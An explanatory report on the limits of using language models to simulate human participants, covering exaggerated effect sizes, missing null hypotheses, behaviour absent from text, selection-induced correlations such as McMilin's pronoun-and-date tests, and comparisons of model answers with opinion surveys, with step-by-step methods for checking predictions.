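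Simulated participants can also produce effects where people showed none. In 2024 Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 stand in for the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, usually at a larger size. Where the original study found no effect, GPT-4's answers produced a statistically significant one about 72% of the time. Some of the original studies may have missed real effects, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

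Models seldom suggest that an effect might be absent, either. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the research puzzles from scientists' preprints and asked for hypotheses. The scientists had proposed a null hypothesis, such as "A has no effect on B", in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed one much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null, no model did.

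Bao and colleagues suggest that models may propose few null hypotheses because null results go unpublished (the file drawer problem) or because post-training rewards agreeable answers. Base models did not consistently propose more nulls than their instruction-tuned versions, which counts against post-training as the main cause. This doesn't establish that publication bias is the cause, because scientists propose a null in fewer than one paper in a hundred, and a model that gives its most likely hypothesis each time will therefore almost never propose one.

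### What else can inflate an effect

Researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so a model whose answers vary too little will exaggerate the standardised effect even if it correctly predicts how much the treatment changes the average answer. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 0.2 points among both real and simulated people. If the standard deviation is 1 point for the real people and 0.5 for the simulated ones, the standardised effects are 0.2 and 0.4.

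A model may also infer what an experiment is meant to show and answer to match, or it may have memorised the finding. Each explanation needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary too little | Divide the model's effects by the human standard deviation | The exaggeration shrinks |
| The model guesses the hypothesis | Reword the materials to hide their purpose | The exaggeration shrinks |
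| Memorised findings | Compare similar studies released before and after the cutoff | Predictions match the earlier results much better |
| Publication bias in the corpus | Train matched models with and without added null results | The model trained with the null results predicts smaller effects |

The last test requires a lot of resources. An easier way to get some evidence is to use a complete set of studies, published and unpublished, such as the TESS archive. If a model's average prediction for the whole set is close to the average result of the published studies and well above the average result of all the studies, the literature is a likely source of the error. The researcher would first have to rule out low variance, which could produce the same pattern.

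Training on participants' raw answers avoids the write-up stage. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for unseen studies were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. Raw data record a null effect as fully as a strong one, which may explain the gain, but it could equally come from more realistic variation in the answers.

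### Testing and correcting a model's predictions

A user who wants to rely on predicted effects can check them as follows:

1. Draw studies from a list that somebody made before the results were known, such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the American Economic Association's trial registry.
2. Keep the studies whose results came out after the model's cutoff, and ask the researchers for results that they never published.
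3. Ask the model for an effect size, a range, and the probability that the effect is too small to matter.
4. On half of the studies, fit the line *actual effect = a + b × predicted effect*. Check it on the other half.
5. Report the errors for null results separately.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, the correction halves each prediction. The studies used for this correction must include unpublished ones. A model calibrated on the antidepressant articles would predict an average effect of 0.41, and its fit would look excellent because the articles used to check it would also report inflated effects.

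A small human experiment can also supply the correction. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers, even biased ones, sometimes improved an estimate from an unrepresentative human sample. This doesn't always work, so the user has to check that the combined estimate is better than one from the human data alone.

### Warning the model about publication bias

The simplest correction is to tell the model that the literature over-reports positive results and ask it to allow for that. Direct evidence on such prompts is scarce. Vivalt prompted models to consider the relevant literature systematically and, separately, to weigh several scenarios. Neither prompt changed the results much. When Bao and colleagues encouraged AI judges to give more extreme ratings to research ideas, the standard deviation of the ratings rose by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale.

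A warning should help most where someone has measured the bias and published the figure. Asking about "all antidepressant trials registered with the FDA" instead of "antidepressant studies" could lead a model to use the 51% success rate. For a subject that nobody has audited, the size of any reduction in the model's estimates is a guess. Halving every estimate is the same as setting *b* to 0.5 without any data, and it will make accurate predictions worse. A user can test whether the warning helps by running the prompt with and without it on the same registered studies. Even a reduction of the right size would not show which effects are zero.

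## Finding behaviour that seldom reaches text

An unpublished trial at least leaves data in somebody's files, but most of what people do leaves no written trace. Four kinds of behaviour are especially likely to be missing from a training corpus, and a family supper can illustrate all of them:

- Speech that nobody transcribes. The parents spend ten minutes working out who will collect the children on Thursday.
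- Conduct that people hide. The father has told his doctor that he gave up smoking, and after the meal he smokes behind the garage.
- Skills that people cannot put into words. The grandmother can smell when the lentils are done, but her recipe just says to cook them until they are ready.
- The lives of people who rarely post. The neighbour eating alone next door has never written anything online.

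The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people have but struggle to put into words, such as cycling. Riders who start to tip to the right steer to the right, but few could tell you that they do. Polanyi and others have written this rule down, so a text predictor can repeat it, but most skills have no such rule in print. Conduct that people hide sometimes reaches text through anonymous forums and court reports, but mostly when it has caused trouble.

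### How much people say

Speech is the easiest of these to measure. Volunteers carry a small recorder that captures about 30 seconds of sound every 12 minutes (The Tyee, *Talking Less Scrolling More*, 2026). Researchers count the recorded words and use them to estimate a daily total. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl combined 22 such studies from 2005 to 2019, with about 2,200 participants. Mehl says in a University of Arizona interview, *Are we talking less?*, that the daily average fell by 338 words each year, from around 16,000 in 2005 to around 12,700 by 2019.

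Those figures are slightly inconsistent. If the daily count fell by 338 words each year for 14 years, it would end at about 11,300, so 12,700 may be an average over the whole period. The difference hardly matters for a rough estimate, since multiplying either number by a world population of about 8.3 billion gives 94 to 105 trillion words a day. The true figure could well be lower, because the participants were mostly Americans, the population includes babies, and the decline may have continued since 2019. According to The Psychologist, an earlier analysis of such recordings covered only four countries.

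Common Corpus, an open collection of two trillion tokens, holds about 1.5 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. If people together speak 100 trillion words a day, they say that much in about twenty minutes, and would take eight or nine hours to match the 47 trillion tokens of English web text that Reflection AI had before filtering.

Talk differs from writing in content as well as volume, though the difference in volume alone doesn't prove distortion. People at a table talk about what is in front of them and what they already share. Writers mostly address readers who were not there, and reporting bias tends to remove these subjects from what they write.

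### Who does the writing

In 2019 the Pew Research Center linked a national survey of US adults to the respondents' Twitter accounts and found that the most active tenth of users had written 80% of the tweets. In 2024 it reported that the quarter of US adult TikTok users who posted most had produced 98% of the public videos.

Pew's Twitter figures imply that the average user in the most active tenth wrote 36 times as many tweets as the average user in the rest. Suppose 60% of the heavy users and 40% of the others support a policy. Supporters are 42% of users but write 56% of the tweets, so counting tweets would make a minority look like a majority. Pew's surveys show a similar skew in party leaning, with Democrats and people who lean towards them making up 52% of US adults and 60% of adult Twitter users in the 2019 study, and 69% of the most active tenth in a 2020 follow-up.

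Active users may also rate more harshly. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that people who rated more films on the site MovieLens gave lower ratings on average (a rank correlation of −0.37), though the link was much weaker for ratings of CDs (−0.07). But when researchers prompted language models to simulate very active users, the simulated users became easier to please. The absence of people who never rate anything is a larger gap in both the film and CD ratings.

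### Predictions compared with what people did

Many tests of models use surveys, but people often fail to do what they say they will. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites correlations of about 0.25 to 0.50 between people's intentions and their behaviour. A model could match survey answers closely and still be wrong about how people behave.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, 2025) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a sure $5 against a chance of winning $10. A purely calculating player picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. People's choices in 9,831 problems correlated at 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with what people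 chose. When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people chose.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, participants saw somebody's choices and judged how strongly each one showed that the person liked a particular sweet. They reasoned as if the chooser were almost perfectly rational, and GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.97 with theirs. The model may therefore have learned how people expect others to behave. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of health habits, also suggests this, since human raters predicted other people's behaviour no better than models did. If the error lies in people's beliefs about how others behave, collecting more of their writing will not fix it.

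Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found a related problem with facts. They had models answer general-knowledge questions as many named participants. Human guesses vary widely. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer to each of the five questions from an earlier human study was exactly right, and at least the middle half of the simulated crowd gave that answer. Earlier models were less accurate, so Aher and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training that makes models more truthful. The corpus probably contributes too, because web pages state the melting point of aluminium far more often than they record people's wrong guesses.

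Liu and colleagues suggest two sources for their result: editors remove mistakes from published text, and the people who rate answers during post-training may reward what they expect to see. All of their models were post-trained, so they could not separate the two. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. For each pair, they tested which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions, leaving out pairs that failed basic quality checks.

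| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining and other games over many rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

In long games people bluff, bear grudges and repay favours. The base models had evidently learned a good deal about this from text, and post-training made it less visible in their predictions. (The human players faced language models, mostly without being told, so their behaviour towards other people might differ.)

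Post-training usually improved predictions for the gambles, so it is unlikely to be the whole reason that Liu and colleagues' models expected people to calculate too much. Step-by-step reasoning is a better candidate. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation with the expected-value rule fell from 0.94 to 0.28, although its predictions of people also got worse. Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities directly, without having the models reason first.

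Phone app logs record when people ignore things, which people almost never write about. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three months of logs from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Users liked, shared, bought or otherwise responded in fewer than 10% of cases, and models overestimated their engagement by 40% to 60%. Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real ones did, and were too polite to customer service.

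The models benefited much more from a user's past behaviour than from a description of the user. Given past behaviour, Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 at distinguishing what users did from what they did not do, compared with 0.52 when given only a profile and the current situation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Chen and colleagues attribute the models' excessive politeness to post-training, but they tested no base models. Post-training is a plausible cause of the politeness, since complaints are common in text. Missing text is at least as plausible a cause of the excess likes and purchases, since people rarely post about a video they scrolled past.

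### Attempts to supply the missing evidence

Developers can also train a model on behaviour. To build Centaur, Marcel Binz's team in Munich put 160 psychology experiments into plain language, including more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants, and trained a Llama model on the text. Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), predicted participants' choices better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

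*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, which matters more to psychologists than to someone who only wants predictions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the more practical worry that Centaur may have learned patterns peculiar to its dataset. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, add that much smaller models trained on the same kind of data match much of Centaur's accuracy, and that researchers have shown this accuracy mainly within families of closely related studies.

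Even a perfect model of these experiments would cover a narrow range of behaviour, which would not include the father's cigarette or the grandmother's lentils. The participants knew that researchers were watching, and nearly everything they did was a choice that can be described in a sentence. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that most were educated people from industrialised Western countries.

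Transcribing recordings recovers some speech. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, a million hours contains nine billion words, about as many as people worldwide speak in eight seconds. Most of the speech in these videos is also addressed to an audience, which makes it closer to writing than to everyday conversation.

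Video can show skills that people seldom describe in writing. For Ego4D, a research collection released in 2021, 931 people in nine countries wore cameras while they cooked, gardened or repaired things, and recorded about 3,670 hours of video. A model can learn from this footage how hands move when somebody kneads dough, but not how the dough feels or smells. The wearers also knew that the camera was on, so the footage doesn't show behaviour they wanted to hide.

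### Checking a model against records of conduct

No training data fill all these gaps, so a user who wants to predict behaviour should first compare the model's predictions with a record of what people did. Batistoni and colleagues did this with two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden, where administrative records showed who had been vaccinated. Without data from the trial itself, models' predictions of the vaccination rate were off by up to 75 percentage points. A payment of 200 kronor raised the vaccination rate in the Swedish comparison sample by 4.7 points, but four models trained on other vaccination studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

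OLMo 2 did not reproduce the Swedish study's results, even though the study appears in its training data. Three of the four open models, as released, predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, a pattern largely absent from the records. Training the models on a fifth of each trial's participants brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. But their estimates of the treatment effects were no more reliable than a forecast of no effect, and in Sweden a regression on four attitude questions predicted individual outcomes about as well as the models did.

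Time-use diaries cover more of ordinary life. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, gave five models the characteristics of 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey and asked how each person would divide a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. Among groups large enough to analyse, the models were furthest off for Black and married people. For example, married people spent relatively more time on "everything else", which several models barely reflected.

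The prompts may explain part of the error. They included an instruction for the model to maximise its happiness, so it may have described an ideal day instead of a real one like those in the diaries. The printed template also leaves out marital status. A fair test has to give the model the relevant facts and have it describe the same thing the record contains.

Some routines are easy to predict. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) found that basic demographic details were enough for questions about routine time use, and adding more personal information brought no measurable gain. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model's diaries scored 0.69 for overall realism, slightly above the 0.63 for diaries from conventional statistical models, though results on the individual components were mixed.

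The right record depends on the conduct, and each has its own gaps.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time-use diaries | Whole days, at home and outside | What people hide or forget |
| Administrative records | Vaccinations, benefit claims, convictions | Whatever no office registers |
| Phone location data | Journeys and visits | What people do at home |
| App and purchase logs | Viewing, clicks and spending | People who do not use the service |
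| Audio recorders | How much people talk, and when | People who refuse to carry one |

To check what a model has learned about evenings at home, a user could describe a thousand diary respondents to it, name the day of the week, and ask what each person did the day before. Each diary in the American Time Use Survey covers 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and the survey divides its interviews evenly between weekdays and weekends, according to *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026). Weekends therefore supply half of the diaries but make up only two sevenths of days, so the user has to apply the survey's weights before comparing averages.

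The user should then compare how much people differ from one another in the model's predictions and in the diaries, because a model can get the average supper time right while predicting that everyone eats at the same time. The model must also be more accurate than a forecast that gives each person the average for their age and household. If it is not, the diaries alone are more useful.

The father's diary won't reveal his smoking if he leaves it out. But chemists can estimate a town's nicotine use from its sewage, regardless of what residents tell their doctors. A user could check the model's estimate of the town's total use against that figure, but not its guesses about who smokes.

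## Testing for correlations created by selection

Missing cases can do more than make something look rare. They can also make two unrelated things look connected.

### An encyclopedia that links gender to birth year

Suppose that men and women are equally numerous in every birth year. An encyclopedia has an entry for one man in 1,000, whenever he was born. For women, it has an entry for one in 10,000 of those born in 1850 and one in 2,000 of those born in 1990. For every million men and million women, that gives:

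| Birth year | Men with entries | Women with entries | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1990 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |

Someone who knew only the encyclopedia would conclude that birth year is a good predictor of gender, though the two are essentially unrelated in the general population.

In statistics, a collider is a variable that two others both affect, so called because their arrows meet there in a causal diagram. Here the collider is whether a case has an entry. Collider bias is a correlation between two things that appears because both affect whether a case enters the record. It is also called Berkson's paradox, after a Mayo Clinic statistician who identified it in the 1940s, according to *Taming Entanglement* (2025).

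The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the classic case, in which two independent diseases become negatively correlated among hospital patients. Suppose 10% of 10,000 people have disease A and, independently, 10% have disease B. A hospital admits everyone with either disease and 1% of everyone else. Among its patients, 10% of the 1,000 with A also have B, compared with 92% of the 981 without A. A model trained on the hospital's notes could learn that A protects people from B.

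Two variables can both affect recording without creating a correlation between them. If the encyclopedia had always admitted women at half the rate of men, women would make up a third of the entries for every birth year, even if both rates had risen tenfold. Selection creates a correlation between sex and birth year only if the ratio between the two rates changes over time.

The real record looks similar. *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) found that 15.5% of 893,380 English Wikipedia biographies were about women. The share was consistently higher for people born from 1943 onwards. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) puts the overall share at about 17%.

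Selection may also have linked gender to fame. In *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016) found that women with Wikipedia biographies were slightly more notable than the men, by measures such as how many language editions covered them. A higher standard of notability for women would produce this gap. The data cannot show whether that standard came from Wikipedia's editors or from society and other media.

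### Pronouns and dates in BERT and RoBERTa

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models had absorbed a correlation of this kind. The causal diagram behind the test has date and gender both affecting a person's access to resources, which affects who gets a biography:

date → access ← gender, with a further arrow from access to S.

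The diagram has no arrow between date and gender. Date and access also affect the text's content, and gender affects the pronouns. The text does not record access, and the diagram fails the recoverability test described earlier.

The test sentences mention only a person, a stage of life and a year, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." McMilin left out old age because women outlive men in many places. The years ran from 1801 to 2011. For each year, McMilin averaged over 36 sentences the probabilities that BERT and RoBERTa gave to female and male words in the blank. Other versions replaced the year with one of twenty countries, ordered from least to most gender-equal, or with the name of a subreddit (a forum on Reddit), ordered by women's share of its commenters. The table gives the correlation between position in the list and each probability, for the large version of each model.

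| List | Female, BERT | Female, RoBERTa | Male, BERT | Male, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.83 | 0.76 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Countries | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| Subreddits | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.30 |

The probability of a female word rose with the year, as the diagram predicts. But a correlation of 0.83 indicates a steady rise, not necessarily a large one, and averaging over 36 sentences raises the correlation by removing much of the noise. The probability of a male word hardly fell. McMilin notes that both models were more likely to predict gendered pronouns of either kind for dates after 2000.

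The subreddit comparison was meant to isolate selection. Many forum topics, such as American football, attract more of one gender anyway, so a correlation between topic and gender would not be enough to show selection. But RoBERTa's training data, unlike BERT's, included pages that Reddit users had linked to. If unequal access to Reddit caused the correlation, it should appear in RoBERTa and not in BERT, and McMilin found this pattern.

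This is weak evidence. The list has only 61 forums, so the gap between 0.34 and 0.05 could be due to chance. RoBERTa also had more training data of other kinds, from which it could have learned who follows American football. McMilin asks for more robust testing. Both models are now very old, so the results matter mainly as a demonstration of the method.

### Why the prompt has to leave the answer open

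McMilin's follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), offers a thought experiment. You might toss a coin to guess the gender of a random person born in 1801, but if you knew that the person had a Wikipedia page, you would do better to guess a man. A model that has seen only the selected record has no basis for giving even odds on the random person.

The follow-up used pairs of sentences like these:

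- The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination.
- The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week.

In the first sentence, the pronoun refers to the man, who is at risk, so its gender is known. In the second, it refers to the doctor, who is going on vacation and whose gender isn't given. McMilin put a date in front of each sentence and measured how much RoBERTa's probability of a female pronoun changed between the earliest and latest dates. It changed by 0.1 percentage points in the first sentence and 14 in the second. Both sentences contain the word "man", so the model was evidently tracking whom the pronoun referred to.

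The difference arises because training teaches a model to use the date only where it improves prediction. Writers call a man "he" whatever the year, so once the text has identified someone as a man, the date can't improve the prediction of the pronoun. When the text hasn't indicated the person's gender, the date is one of the few clues left, and it helps because it correlates with gender in the selected record.

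In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) reproduced this selection effect in a simulation without language. Two independent random quantities determined which 5% of cases entered a dataset, which made the quantities correlated within it. Selection barely changed the relationship between input and answer when the input contained real information about the answer, but produced the whole relationship when it contained none.

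### Larger models

The 2024 study extended the date and country tests to models from a small BERT to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, the newest GPT-4 model at the time. The BERT and GPT families generally showed similar correlations. Two other families, BART and UL2, showed the smallest correlations, though they also gave gendered pronouns little probability. Model size made relatively little difference across a thousandfold range of parameter counts.

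Post-training had the largest effect, but part of this could come from the measurement, because McMilin used raw probabilities. If post-training raised the combined probability of "she" and "he" from 40% in the base model to 80%, the slope against date would double even with the odds of "she" against "he" unchanged at every date.

McMilin also used the correlation to detect prompts that leave gender open. If changing the date shifts the pronoun's probability by more than half a percentage point, the prompt is probably open. On a set of sentences like the ones about the doctor, this rule caught 74% of open prompts for one version of GPT-3.5 and wrongly flagged 5% of prompts that determine gender. For GPT-4 it caught only 24%, with no false alarms. McMilin suggests that the well-known test sentences may have been in newer models' training data. A shift is good evidence that a prompt is open,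 but the absence of a shift doesn't show that the prompt determines gender.

### Running the test

The same method works for any pair of variables:

1. Pick two variables that an unselected source, such as a census, shows to be independent in the world.
2. Name the path by which both affect recording, and explain why the ratio of recording rates should change from one group to another.
3. Predict the sign before running anything. If the rates are known, predict the size too. In the encyclopedia example, the odds of a woman should rise fivefold between 1850 and 1990.
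4. Write prompts that state one variable and leave the other open, in many wordings. Compare odds instead of raw probabilities.
5. Add control prompts that settle the answer. The effect should nearly vanish.
6. Compare models or corpora with and without the path.

The last step is the hardest, because two models usually differ in many ways. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 25 models, each with a billion parameters, that differ only in their training data. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought gender stereotype scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but moved racial stereotype scores in opposite directions on the two. Stereotype benchmarks do not test for collider bias, since many of the associations in them have other causes. But running McMilin's subreddit test on the models trained with and without Reddit would be a much fairer comparison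 than BERT against RoBERTa.

A test for correlations created by selection would need several training runs of each kind it compares, because the random seed alone can change the results. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their training seed, the models' scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

### Other explanations for a correlation

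Some variables that look independent are actually associated, so a correlation between them may not come from selection. McMilin's list of countries includes Saudi Arabia, where men outnumber women because of migrant workers, so a lower probability of "she" there is partly correct. Dates are safer to test with because the ratio of boys to girls at birth hardly changes.

Two illnesses may occur together in medical notes because they share a cause, such as smoking. This correlation would also appear in a survey of the whole population, and would shrink among people who smoke the same amount. By contrast, a correlation created by collider bias appears only among the selected cases.

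A model could link dates to gender because writers choose different topics for different periods, even if the mix of men and women within each topic never changed. For example, a sentence set in 1916 may suggest a story about soldiers, and in the Wikipedia data of Graells-Garrido and colleagues, women were 1.7% of military figures and 25% of artists. To check for this, an auditor can name the topic in the prompt and see whether the date still affects the predicted gender.

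Earlier writers often used "he" for a person of either sex. A model that imitates them would produce fewer female pronouns for early dates even if its sources covered men and women equally. Asking the model for a first name instead of a pronoun would avoid this.

### Remedies

McMilin argues that balancing the data cannot remove these correlations, which is true only without outside information. The encyclopedia's editors could remove theirs by reweighting, counting each woman born in 1850 ten times and each woman born in 1990 twice, but they would need to know the true proportions and label every entry.

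Another approach looks for relationships that stay the same across datasets. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it on classifiers in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* by deliberately creating selection bias. In one task, the classifier had to distinguish romance films from thrillers by their descriptions. The researchers subsampled the data so that romances with long descriptions and thrillers with short ones made up 70% of one training set and 90% of another. The final test had only romances with short descriptions and thrillers with long ones.

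Ordinary training pools the two sets and uses any feature that helps, including length. Invariant risk minimisation keeps them apart and minimises

Σ<sub>e</sub> [R<sub>e</sub>(Φ) + λ‖∇<sub>w|w=1</sub> R<sub>e</sub>(w·Φ)‖²],

where R<sub>e</sub> is the loss on training set e, Φ is the classifier's output and λ is the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how much the loss on one set would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down. Length deserves more weight in the 90% set than in the 70% set, so relying on it leaves a gradient in at least one of them. Words about the plot are equally informative in both. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three tasks with selection bias.

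| Task | Ordinary, similar data | Invariant, similar data | Ordinary, reversed data | Invariant, reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| News topic | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Romance or thriller | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

The method lost 4 to 8 points on data like the training data and gained 8 to 49 when the pattern reversed. It works only if the strength of the false correlation differs between training sets. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single layer on top of a small frozen model, so the results may not carry over to training a whole language model.

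Open prompts are a harder case because removing the correlation would not correct the predicted share of women. A film description contains plot words that a model can still use, but "In 1850, ___ was a teenager" contains no clue to gender except the date. A model that learned to ignore the date would give the same answer for every year. If it had learned from equal-sized samples of births from 1850 and 1990, it would predict 23% women, the share across both sets of entries.

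Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, treat a reasoning problem as a collider between the events it mentions and its logical structure. They had a language model replace the events with random letters, then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on 100 such problems. On logic puzzles that contradict common sense, it got 84% right, compared with 62% after ordinary fine-tuning. On puzzles that agree with common sense, it got 89% right, compared with almost 100% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing the events works because they are irrelevant to the logic. It cannot help show how common an event is, because the event itself would be removed from the question.

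For many uses, the simplest remedy is to choose the variable's value outside the model. Someone generating a thousand characters born in 1850 can make half of them women and half men, and state each character's gender in the prompt. This corrects the proportions, but the model's descriptions of the women may still reflect the few who were famous enough to be recorded.

### Evidence on current models

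No published study appears to have repeated McMilin's test on the leading models of 2026. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests whether models recognise Berkson's paradox when they analyse a dataset, but a model could explain the paradox correctly and still reproduce it in a story.

Studies of generated text show that models can strongly favor either gender by default. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models typically made 65% to more than 80% of the characters in their stories female. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that when models wrote media content in local languages, the share of men was close to the roughly 75% that researchers have counted in film and television. A constant bias towards either gender doesn't create a correlation with date, but it can hide one. If a model makes 97% of characters born in 1850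 female, the share can be at most three percentage points higher for characters born in 1990.

Many chat products do not show the model's probabilities, but a user can estimate them by sampling. Five hundred short stories about a teenager in 1850 and another five hundred about one in 1990 would easily reveal a difference as large as 9% versus 33%, but could miss a difference of three or four percentage points.

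## Finding which people a model's answers resemble

Researchers can also find out whose opinions a model reproduces by sampling its answers to survey questions and comparing them with people's answers. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked adults around the world about religion, trust, family and politics for about four decades. For the United States, many use Pew Research Center surveys.

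### How to make the comparison

1. Choose questions with fixed answers from a survey of a representative sample of the target population.
2. Calculate the human distribution of answers from the full survey, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does, even if the model will stand in for only a few hundred respondents.
3. Put each question to the model in the survey's own words and collect several hundred answers or more.
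4. Count the refusals and unusable answers.
5. Compare the distributions question by question, and check whether the model beats a simple rule such as giving every option an equal share.
6. Report the spread of the answers and the differences between groups as well as the averages.

The usual measure of fit is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match.

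A model's answers can have the same mean and variance as a population's and still fit it poorly. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes a model that answered on a five-point scale with no respondent described in its prompt. It put 60% of its answers on the midpoint and the rest at the two ends. Suppose each end got 20%. A population that split 15%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 15% would have the same mean and variance, but 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match it. The two differ in entropy, which is highest when all options are equally common. It is 1.4 bits for the model and 2.3 for the population.

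The spread of a thousand answers to one prompt also depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, so the answers can't be treated as coming from a thousand people. Raising the temperature did not fix the problem in that study, but describing a respondent in the prompt did.

### How order, format and language change the result

In a conversation with a model, every earlier question and answer becomes part of the next prompt. An auditor can start a new conversation for each survey question, or ask all the questions in one conversation, in the survey's order, so that the model gets the same context as the human respondents. The two methods may give different results, so the auditor should report which one they used.

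The order of the answer options matters too, because a model may pick an option because of its position or label. If a model always picked the first of four options, shuffling them would give each option 25% of the answers, and the pooled results would look like those of a divided public. Checking each ordering separately shows whether the model's most frequent answer changes with the order.

An auditor can sample answers, read the probabilities of the answer labels, or ask the model to state the whole distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared sampled and stated answers from GPT-4o on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew surveys by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in 2023. For the sampled answers, the model responded as 100 personas, which were briefly described imaginary respondents.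 The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the Pew results, compared with 0.22 when a single prompt asked for the public's distribution.

The sampled answers hardly varied. In a smaller test, Jang and colleagues repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times, and 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. The model also picked 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, so the problem isn't specific to opinions. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) also found that the method used to generate a model's answers strongly affected how well they matched individual people's answers.

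Changing the language of the prompt is a poor substitute for naming the population. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put 13 moral questions to gpt-4o-mini in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The same Spanish answers were therefore used for both Argentina and Mexico. Kenya's score was based 86% on English answers, because most Kenyan interviews were in English. A poor match for Kenya may only mean that asking in English does not lead the model to answer as a Kenyan would.

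### Closest to the United States, but still an outlier

Early studies found that models' answers often resembled opinion in the United States, other English-speaking countries, and Protestant European countries. One of these studies introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a counterpart to OpinionQA that uses questions from international surveys.

The best-known comparison from this period is *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), which compared World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations with 1,000 answers per question sampled from OpenAI's GPT. It measured GPT's similarity to each nation by correlating people's average answers with GPT's across 262 variables. This similarity fell as a nation's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with a distance score. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United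 States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The correlation shows which nations GPT resembled more, but not how closely it resembled any of them. When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to fewer dimensions, GPT was an outlier relative to the human populations on the third and fourth. They thought training text written by people in WEIRD societies was the most likely reason GPT resembled some nations more than others, but they did not test a base model or examine a corpus.

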